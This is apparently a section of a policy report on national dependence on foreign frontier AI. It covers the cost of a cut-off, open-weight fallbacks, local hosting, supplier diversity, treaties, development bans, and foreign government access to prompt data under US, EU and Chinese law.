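By early December 2026, the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been gone for five months, but the government still had the power it had used to impose them.

Under an executive order issued on 2 June, ten days before the letter, developers can let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The order, as quoted in Fortune (2026), states that this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". HSF Kramer doubts that this is voluntary in practice, since a company that declines may get a letter like the one Anthropic received.

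The White House finished the detailed rules in August and kept them secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the rules, reported that they cover closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and exclude open models. Selected partners will get early access, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any would be foreign. An importing government therefore cannot look up what would lead Washington to delay a model or whether its own agencies would qualify for early access.

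In November the Commerce Department issued new rules for chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that chip sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. The department now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rules target access to chips and servers, and does not mention subscriptions to models.

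The same rule formally removed the export classification for model parameters that the Biden administration had created. A bank in Singapore can therefore subscribe to Claude without an American licence, but a Singaporean company may need one to buy the chips to run a model itself. That could change if the Remote Access Security Act becomes law. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported in mid-November that the bill had passed the House and that senators were working on tougher measures. The bill is aimed at China, but it would give the department a much firmer legal basis for another order like the one in June.

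### Why control of a hub gives a government power

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a government can use a commercial network to pressure others. Many networks grow around a few hubs because new users prefer to join where most others already are. Banks around the world, for example, send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. After heavy American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with EU sanctions, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

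Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI works similarly, except that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them. The June order shows that the US government can cut off access to this hub, but not that it would do so to force concessions from an ally. Its stated purpose was to stop cyberattacks, and the government asked foreign countries for nothing in return. The United Arab Emirates is a better example of bargaining, since it accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

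Woodward and Rogoyski note that China's government could also restrict future Chinese models, for instance if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries worried about American cut-offs may turn to Chinese AI, which would partly replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

A country can't stockpile a hosted AI service as it can oil, because the supplier's computers produce each answer when a customer asks for it. Net oil importers in the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and tankers already at sea keep arriving for weeks after an exporter stops loading. Access to a hosted AI service can end within 90 minutes. A country can store the parameters of open-weight models, but not those of Claude or ChatGPT. After a cut-off, the importer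 keeps the software, designs and reports it has already made with AI, but it can't use the model for new work or run anything that depends on it, such as a customer service agent.

### GPS and Galileo

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is an example of a service that allies depend on but one government controls. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. It then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the signal in a region during a crisis.

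The European Union built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though GPS was free, worked well, and the United States had never cut off its European allies. Galileo has cost well over €10 billion. Russia restored GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that friendly governments pay for duplicates because no assurance of access is fully credible. They think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, since private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

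The United States also objected to Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS. In 2001 the Pentagon warned European defence ministers that Galileo's planned signals could interfere with military use of GPS, and the two sides did not reach an agreement until 2004.

Copying GPS was easier than copying frontier AI would be. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, about 17 years after the EU launched the project, and it was still useful because satellite navigation had changed fairly slowly. A frontier model that took even three years to build would be far behind by the time it was finished. Even so, Kerry counts 46 countries that are putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects, many of which began before June.

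### How large is the expected loss?

The cost of possible cut-offs in an average year depends on four things:

expected yearly loss = probability of a cut-off in a year × duration in years × yearly value that depends on the model × share that the next best model cannot replace

Take the imaginary country from the previous section that is about as rich as Norway, with a GDP of $500 billion, and suppose that using AI adds 5 per cent to its income, or $25 billion a year. If $10 billion of that depends on one model, and the next best model can do 90 per cent as much, an 18-day suspension costs:

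$10 billion × 18/365 × 0.10 = $49 million

If there is a 50 per cent chance of this each year, the expected annual loss is about $25 million, or 0.005 per cent of GDP. The table compares this event with two worse ones. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Event | Yearly probability | Value that depends on it | Share not replaceable | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
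| One model suspended for 18 days | 50% | $10 billion | 10% | $49 million | $25 million |
| All American hosted services cut off for 18 days | 5% | $25 billion | 50% | $616 million | $31 million |
| All American hosted services cut off for a year | 1% | $25 billion | 40% | $10 billion | $100 million |

The share that cannot be replaced is slightly lower in the last row because firms would have time to switch to Chinese or open models. Even so, the rarest event contributes most to the expected loss. It would cost 2 per cent of GDP, about as much as a moderate recession. Most governments would pay more than $100 million a year to avoid a 1 per cent chance of that, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires.

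The formula probably underestimates the damage. It spreads the loss evenly over time, but the first days, when work stops and staff look for a replacement, are usually the worst. It also assumes that the next best supplier can take on everyone who needs it. In June, Anthropic could move its customers to Opus 4.8 on its own computers. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so if all American services stopped, the remaining suppliers could not serve everyone who wanted to switch.

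A government is most likely to restrict access during a war or a wave of cyberattacks, when the importer needs the best models most. The importer can also be harmed without a cut-off, if it changes its trade or foreign policy because it fears losing access. The formula does not include this harm.

### What a development ban adds

Every importing country already bears this risk. For Norway, a development ban would change none of the four terms at first.

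A ban on development would leave France worse off during a long cut-off, because a French ministry would much rather have a current Mistral model than one from before the ban.

The United States could at first fall back on its own finished models, which would be excellent, but they would become outdated. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, their models would be 27 months ahead of the last American ones three years after the ban. Suppose AI adds $1.5 trillion a year to American income, all of it from Chinese models once China takes the lead, and the old American models could replace 90 per cent of this at first but only 70 per cent later. The cost of an 18-day Chinese cut-off would then rise from about $7 billion to $22 billion. The government could repeal the ban in an emergency, but by then many researchers would have left for other work, and training a new model takes months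 even with a full staff.

A ban also weakens a country's negotiating position. When Salla called for Europe to build its own frontier AI, she was in effect threatening American companies with a new competitor if American access is unreliable. A country with a development ban cannot make that threat unless it is willing to repeal the law. It may still have other leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a ban on training AI would not affect that. A supplier that earns much of its revenue abroad, as Anthropic does, also has a strong reason to argue for access. But Anthropic also wanted to keep its foreign customers in June, and the government overruled it.

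The supplier's government might also object to the ban itself. This seems unlikely if a small country only stops its own companies from training frontier models. American developers would lose a potential competitor and keep their customers, and officials in Washington might find such a country easier to trust with the newest models. A dispute is more likely if the law reaches beyond the country's borders. A rule that stopped Dutch citizens from helping with frontier training abroad could prevent ASML from servicing machines that make chips for American laboratories. The British bill would oblige the government to campaign for a worldwide ban, which would threaten the suppliers' whole business. The United States broke off trade talks with Canada over Canada's digital services tax, a much smaller matter.

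An importer also depends on producer countries not banning development themselves. If Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, American companies could not train new advanced models during the pause, and foreign customers would have to keep using existing models or buy from China. Many supporters of a development ban would welcome that result, but a finance ministry should not count on improvements in imported AI that its own government is trying to stop.

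## How far can open models, local hosting and contracts reduce the dependence?

An importing country can protect its most important services from a cut-off for a tiny fraction of the cost of building a frontier model. Its best protection is a stored copy of an open-weight model and enough computers to run it. No foreign government can switch that off, but the model will only be about as good as the best closed models were four to ten months earlier. Local hosting, extra suppliers and access agreements protect against fewer risks. A development ban allows all of these measures but rules out building a frontier model, alone or with other countries.

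### Keeping a copy of an open model

Once a hospital has downloaded a model's parameters, the developer can't withdraw the model, raise its price or change how it answers. The hospital can also fine-tune the model on its own records. Quach and Huang point out that fine-tuning makes a model better at a particular task but doesn't improve its general reasoning beyond the released version's. The hospital has to wait for the next release to get better general reasoning.

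Quach and Huang estimated that open models were four to six months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch index in June 2026, and found that open models had never caught up. Epoch AI calculates an average lag of four months since January 2026; its earlier calculation gave three. These averages may understate the lag, because Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points, which is six to seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 to 15 points a year.

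Developers can also train on the questions in public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post comparing results from 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. For cybersecurity, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found a lag of four to seven months in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October.

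A lag of a few months can mean a large difference on hard tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary subscriber would not get the same help. A cyber defence agency would still notice the difference, but an office that uses AI to check invoices probably would not.

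### What it takes to run one

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models each have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, each model takes up about 671 gigabytes of memory on AI chips, and each conversation takes up more. The model uses only about 37 billion parameters for any one token, but these vary from token to token, so all 671 billion have to stay in fast memory.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine chips could barely hold the parameters. Two servers with eight chips each would be more practical, and would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen chips is also the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Kimi K3 would exceed that limit, because its developer recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost about $2 million at the same price per chip.

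A company can rent the chips from a cloud provider instead. If the provider raises its prices or withdraws, the company can take its model elsewhere. But it still needs a provider with available chips, and an American provider is subject to American orders wherever its customers are.

A country needs many such installations. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year for testing and skilled staff.

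We can test whether this is worth buying by returning to the imaginary country from the previous section, which gains $25 billion a year from AI. Suppose it spends $150 million on equipment that lasts five years and $20 million a year on staff, a total of $50 million a year. The equipment supports work worth $5 billion a year. If all American services stopped, the country would lose 15 per cent of that value, compared with 40 to 50 per cent without the equipment. If we again assume a 5 per cent chance each year of an 18-day cut-off and a 1 per cent chance of a year-long one, the equipment saves about $17 million in an average year, compared with its annual cost of $50 million.

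The equipment is therefore expensive insurance if it is kept only for emergencies. It makes much more sense for ministries and hospitals to use it every day, because it then replaces some of their subscriptions and they can see whether the fallback works. Quach and Huang stress that a stored model offers little protection unless an organisation has built it into its work and tests it periodically.

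### Will China keep releasing its models?

The best open models are Chinese, so an importer that relies on them also relies on Chinese policy. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In a speech later that month, President Xi called for openness and open source, but also for "security and controllability". Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

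In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using it through a website, app or software interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang report that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, essentially as soon as the developer files the paperwork.

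Part of the system is already in force. An announcement by China's commerce ministry, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The Chinese draft controls model parameters but not hosted services, whereas the American order in June stopped a hosted service. A country that downloads Chinese models to become more independent is therefore using the kind of access that China has chosen to regulate. The regulation is light for now. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is letting models flow while making clear that it could stop them.

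If China stopped releasing open models, importers could keep using the ones they had but would get no new ones. A fallback that began six months behind the frontier would be 18 months behind after a year without new releases. Meta and Mistral also publish open models, but after an American development ban the rest of the world would depend even more on China.

The United States might also restrict Chinese open models. After reports in July that it was considering this, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the models' parameters, since a download site can close as easily as a hosted service.

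### Hosting a closed model at home

When a supplier installs a closed model in the importing country, the data can stay there, local staff can run the machines, and a damaged undersea cable won't interrupt the service. The supplier still decides which version to offer, what to charge and which requests the model refuses. Suppliers usually encrypt the parameters, so the customer can't copy the model and run it independently.

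Local hosting would not have helped in June. Companies that used the two Anthropic models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic no matter who ran the servers.

A supplier can usually disable a distant installation by refusing to renew its licence key. Some installations, including a version of Gemini that Google sells, have no outside connection. These might keep working for a while after a cut-off, but the customer would get no updates and could be breaking its contract or American law.

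*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes between keeping data in a country and controlling the technology that processes it. Singh and Sengupta also warn that a model's behaviour can drift as the supplier updates it, so the country needs staff who can test each new version. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 per cent have a foreign partner, usually American. According to the index, countries that build data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up depending on other American technology, such as chips.

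Local hosting is therefore worth paying for mainly to protect data and avoid technical failures. It offers little protection if a foreign government decides to end access.

### Several suppliers, one government

A bank that can switch between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini is well protected if one supplier goes bankrupt, raises prices or withdraws a model. But all three suppliers are American. Quach and Huang find that American platforms receive about 70 to 96 per cent of chatbot traffic in most of the ASEAN+3 economies other than China. The Remote Access Security Act would give the US government firmer legal grounds to restrict all three suppliers at once. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) argues against broad restrictions because foreign customers would turn to America's competitors.

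The value of an extra American supplier falls quickly:

chance of losing all American suppliers = g + (1 − g) × pⁿ

Here n is the number of suppliers, g is the chance that the US government cuts them all off in a crisis, and p is the chance that any one of them fails for its own reasons. Suppose g is 5 per cent and p is 10 per cent. A customer with one supplier has a 14.5 per cent chance of losing access. A second supplier reduces this to 6 per cent, and a third only to 5.1 per cent. Adding more suppliers can never reduce it below 5 per cent.

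If the customer has two American suppliers and adds a Chinese one with the same risks, the chance of losing all three is about 0.9 per cent. This assumes that the American and Chinese governments act independently, but in a confrontation both might restrict access at once.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keeping an open-weight model hosted domestically as a fallback. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national security agencies to use models from a variety of suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

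Being ready to switch suppliers costs more than the extra subscriptions, because an organisation has to test its work on every model, keep its data in formats that other systems can read, and avoid features that only one supplier offers. Quach and Huang suggest that governments require these measures when they buy AI. Many companies already use several models because prices and quality change often.

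### What could a contract or treaty promise?

A contract can require the supplier to give notice before it retires a model, limit price rises, help the customer move and refund unused credit, but it can't make the supplier disobey its own government. Most customers in June had no claim against Anthropic, which had stopped the service because the law required it.

A customer could ask the supplier to leave a copy of the parameters with a trustee abroad, who would release them if the service stopped. Software buyers sometimes make such arrangements for source code. A frontier developer would probably refuse, because the parameters are its most valuable asset and sending them abroad could require an export licence.

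A treaty would bind the government that can order the cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that importing countries seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. They compare this with agreements that secure supplies of energy and military equipment. Even a month's notice would help a good deal, since Anthropic had 90 minutes in June.

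The supplier's government could still break the treaty or withdraw from it. Trade agreements also usually contain an exception for national security, which is the reason the US government gave in June. A treaty would therefore make a cut-off slower and more embarrassing, but would not prevent it.

The importer may also have to offer something in return, as the United Arab Emirates did when it limited its technology cooperation with China. Xie and Huang report that China also promises preferential access, in the form of easier technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Small countries could get better terms by negotiating together, and Quach and Huang suggest that they buy AI jointly for public institutions and researchers.

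### AMRO's ladder of control

Quach and Huang, of the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), arrange the main kinds of access on a ladder. Each step gives the user more control and costs more. This report adds the last column, which shows the effect of a development ban.

| Kind of access | Capability | Cost | What the user gains control over | Under a development ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
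| Closed model through an app or software interface | Frontier | Lowest | Prompts and the work built around the model | Legal |
| Closed model with the user's own document search, or fine-tuned by the supplier | Frontier | Adds data storage and engineering | Its own data and part of the model's behaviour | Document search legal, fine-tuning uncertain |
| Open-weight model on a foreign cloud | Near frontier | Adds cloud rental | Choice of version, fine-tuning | Legal, except perhaps fine-tuning |
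| Open-weight model on domestic computers | Near frontier | High and mostly fixed | The computers and all the data | Legal, but large clusters may need inspection |
| Model trained and hosted at home | Depends on investment | Very high | Training data and rules of behaviour | Illegal at the frontier |

No kind of access on the ladder is best for capability, control and cost all at once, so Quach and Huang recommend choosing separately for each use. They would use the first kind on the ladder for low-stakes work in large volumes, and open models on domestic computers for payments, official statistics and public records. They call the minimum that a country should be able to run by itself a "controllable productivity floor". Even a country that trains its own model usually depends on foreign chips.

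The important step for protection against a cut-off is moving from the second kind of access to the third, where the user first holds the parameters. A company can spend heavily on connecting its documents to a closed model and still be no safer than an ordinary subscriber. It may even be worse off, because it has more to rebuild if the model becomes unavailable.

### Building everything at home, alone or together

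Full self-sufficiency costs far more than a fallback. In *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back*, Mohanty gives estimates by the consultancy Oxford Economics of the extra direct costs governments would pay from 2025 to 2035 if they required every part of their AI systems to be domestically owned. The comparison is with a policy that allows foreign suppliers but checks them.

| Country | Extra direct cost ($ billion) | Share of GDP over the period (%) |
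|---|---|---|
| Japan | 149.7 | 0.3 |
| India | 102.5 | 0.2 |
| Singapore | 29.1 | 0.4 |

Japan's bill is about a thousand times the $150 million fallback in the earlier example. Mohanty also expects firms to adopt AI three to five years later, because they would have to wait for domestic systems and pay more for them. He estimates the lost GDP by 2035 at $58.2 billion for Japan and $54.7 billion for India, but doesn't make clear whether these are losses in one year or in total.

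Mohanty doesn't say who commissioned the study. This matters because American cloud companies would lose business under such rules and would welcome these findings. The study also tests an extreme policy that few governments are seriously considering, so its findings are of little use for estimating the cost of a modest domestic reserve.

Countries could instead share the cost of one frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money and computing power to stay at the frontier alone. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while running costs rise with use, so countries save most by sharing the training.

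One memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and its computing cluster $20.6 billion. Ten countries could split the cost of the cluster at about $2 billion each, before paying for staff, failed experiments and the next generation of chips. These projections may be too low, because the memo puts a leading run in 2026 at $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5 billion to $10 billion for that year.

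Abecassis and colleagues argue that open models aren't enough, because security agencies will press developers to stop releasing them once the models become dangerous. China's draft rules make this more plausible. The memo is less convincing about staff. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who moved to American laboratories years ago and might not return.

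A joint project would also rely on American chips at first, and its members would have to agree on where to put the data centres and who could use the model. Abecassis and colleagues cite precedents such as Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN, but these succeeded in fields that changed more slowly than AI. Even so, a joint model is the only remedy discussed here that could give these countries frontier capability under their own control.

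### What a development ban rules out

A country with a development ban could not train a national frontier model or host the training of a joint one. If the ban applied only within its territory, the country could still help pay for a model trained in another member country and receive a licence to use it. A broad "do-not-assist" rule would forbid that too.

Fine-tuning an open model is clearly legal only if the law counts just the computation added at home. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter open model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the 10^25 threshold in the American bill. A law that also counted the original training could therefore forbid fine-tuning even this older model.

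Such a law could stop useful local work like AI Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, which large foreign developers often serve less well. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning a model for a national language costs less than $10 million. The law would not affect document search, which adds text to the prompt without changing any parameters.

Hosting models is legal under a ban that covers only development, but inspectors would have to watch the larger sites because they could also be used to train models. Britain's public AI computers, for example, can perform 21 billion billion operations a second at top speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, they could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in two weeks.

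The ban also leaves many skills intact. Engineers would still split large models across many chips, connect them to hospital or tax systems, and test each new version for errors and security flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute already does much of its testing on models that foreign companies built. But fewer people would know how to train a large model. If China and other producers stopped releasing open models, a country with a ban would have to change the law and then find people who still knew how to train models before it could try to improve the last one it had.

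## Who can see and control the data sent to foreign models?

The supplier of a hosted AI service can usually read what its customers send, and the supplier's government can order it to hand over whatever it has kept. A development ban increases this exposure only if it moves work from domestic models to foreign ones. Norway has no work on domestic models to move, France has a little, and the United States has a great deal.

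### One patient summary, there and back

Suppose a hospital in Oslo uses an OpenAI model to summarise a patient's notes before an operation. The hospital's software puts the notes and an instruction into one message, encrypts it and sends it to OpenAI. The receiving server has to decrypt the message because the model can't work on encrypted text. The server's chips hold the decrypted notes in memory while the model writes the summary. The server then encrypts the summary and sends it back.

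OpenAI lets approved business customers choose a region for their data, and charges 10 per cent more for this on recent models. Norway falls in the European region, where OpenAI will store the data and run the model. In Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea, it offers local storage but doesn't promise to run the model locally, so data stored in Britain could be processed in another country. In the United Arab Emirates, it runs only a few older models, and ChatGPT customers who want processing there can use only GPT-5.2.

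According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers who use Anthropic's own API can only choose between letting Claude run anywhere and restricting it to the United States. A hospital that wanted Claude to run in Europe would have to buy it through a cloud company such as Amazon.

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs it uses to look for misuse. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. If the model uses another company's tool, that company receives part of the data and handles it under its own rules. OpenAI's options for storing data in a chosen region don't cover account details and usage statistics, which it may store anywhere.

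OpenAI has not trained on data from its business interface since March 2023 unless the customer agrees, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* contains a similar commitment. A doctor who pastes notes into a personal ChatGPT account gets weaker terms, because OpenAI may train on those conversations unless the doctor opts out.

Software checks most requests for misuse, but people sometimes read them. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company normally keeps everything sent to its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. According to AWS's *Data retention*, if the hospital instead buys Fable 5.1 through Amazon's cloud, Amazon keeps the text for up to 30 days and its staff may review it, but Anthropic does not receive it.

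An AI agent usually sends more data than a chatbot. A doctor who asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's notes chooses which notes to include, but an agent helping to prepare the same patient for surgery might open laboratory results, records of old admissions and letters from other clinics, all of which go to the supplier.

### Privacy, foreign governments and lost value

Data sovereignty is a country's ability to decide under whose law its data are held, read and used, but people use the term to cover several different worries. One is privacy, such as the risk that a patient's notes might reach a hacker or a curious employee. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. A domestic supplier could make the same mistake, so a supplier's competence matters more for privacy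 than its nationality.

A foreign state's access to data depends much more on the supplier's nationality than a hacker's does. A foreign intelligence service might want a minister's medical history, a company's bid for a contract or a draft negotiating position. Even perfect security against hackers would not protect these files if the supplier's own government could legally demand them.

Another worry is lost value, that a foreign company will learn from a country's data and sell the result back. CEPA reported that Aura Salla, the member of the European Parliament who called for European frontier AI in June, also wanted Europe to "reserve our data" for its own technology companies. A contract that forbids the supplier to train on customer data removes most of this risk for business customers, but the supplier still learns which tasks customers such as hospitals use AI for and can design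 products around them.

Most data sent to foreign models is probably worth only modest sums. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit, an online forum with hundreds of millions of users, about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Good medical records are scarcer and could be worth more, but a country would have to send many of them on bad terms before the loss mattered to its economy.

### What American and Chinese law allow

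The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets American authorities with a warrant or other legal order demand data that a company under American jurisdiction controls, even if the company stores it abroad. If an American court issued a warrant for the Oslo hospital's logs, OpenAI would have to hand them over even if they were stored in a European data centre.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, recognises a foreign court's order to hand over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A supplier that receives a US order could therefore have to break either US or European law. The CLOUD Act lets a supplier object that an order conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one, while the EU and Norway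 don't.

In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American intelligence agencies make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners outside the United States without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. It is not publicly settled whether a company that only runs AI models counts as a communications provider, but Congress widened the definition in 2024, and the large cloud companies are clearly covered.

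Section 702 expired in June 2026, but Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that existing court orders let agencies keep collecting data until 17 March 2027. Supporters hope to renew it before then by attaching it to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Privacy advocates first want a warrant requirement, mainly for searches of Americans' messages, which would do little to protect a Norwegian hospital.

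China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to data held abroad, but a Chinese company could not realistically appeal to an independent court. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. American law offers foreigners little protection from intelligence agencies, but it lets companies appeal to judges and publish figures on government demands.

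### Can Europeans still legally send data to the United States?

The GDPR restricts exports of personal data to countries that don't protect it to a similar standard. The European Commission has declared American protection adequate three times. The European Court of Justice struck down the first two decisions, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies for Europeans. The third decision, on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023.

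The EU-US Data Privacy Framework is still in force. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and the French politician Philippe Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. This creates a new problem for the framework because the FTC enforces companies' promises under it, and EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy group noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision approving the framework and calls on the Commission to withdraw that decision. Lawyers for noyb's founder, Max Schrems, are drafting another challenge.

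EU and US officials disagree with him. In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026), a Commission official says the ruling mainly concerns commercial use of data, not government access. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't answer noyb's objection that commercial use also needs an independent regulator. In July, Europe's data protection authorities asked the Commission to review the framework, which more than 3,700 organisations use.

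If the court annulled it, the Oslo hospital could use standard contractual clauses, which are promises the Commission has approved for data exports. But since the 2020 ruling, exporters have had to check whether the destination's surveillance laws make those promises worthless. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States under such clauses. Most companies kept sending data after the 2020 ruling, so another annulment would probably bring legal costs and uncertainty before it stopped anyone from using American AI.

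The EU is also working on a law to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, and it was still in the legislative process in mid-November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). It would create four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that American companies can't meet the standards because of the CLOUD Act. Peters's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) gives the American-led technology industry's case against the proposal.

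Warso and Irion reach nearly the opposite conclusion in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), expecting the law to preserve the status quo. Both sides could be right if the strictest levels exclude American companies but few public bodies have to use those levels.

### The action against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app sends users' conversations to servers in China. European and Korean regulators acted against it soon after it became popular. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it.

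DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025, and in April the country's regulator announced that the company had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, changed its privacy policy and returned to the Korean app stores.

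In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because the company had not shown that German users' data was adequately protected in China. The European Commission has never declared Chinese data protection adequate, so DeepSeek had to show this itself.

None of these cases shows that Chinese intelligence read anyone's prompts. They concern DeepSeek's hosted service, and a German company that runs DeepSeek's open parameters on its own computers sends nothing to China. Storing data outside China doesn't always prevent access from there, though. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, largely because staff in China could open European users' data remotely.

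### How often do governments ask for AI users' data?

OpenAI publishes the number of requests for user data it receives from governments and police. These include requests for content, such as prompts and answers, and for non-content data, such as a user's name or payment record.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
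| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and the first row comes from its report for 2024. Content requests grew elevenfold in 18 months, but 146 is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, which affected 84 accounts. Anthropic reported no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025.

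In one known case from 2025, American agents investigating child abuse obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. The suspect had told an undercover agent about two of his prompts, and the agents asked OpenAI who had written them. Few people would object to that request, but agents could use the same legal process to obtain a foreign company's prompts.

These figures are of little use for measuring spying, because American companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges. Those demands often come with an order not to tell the customer. Anthropic promises to notify users of government requests, except in emergencies or where it believes the law forbids it.

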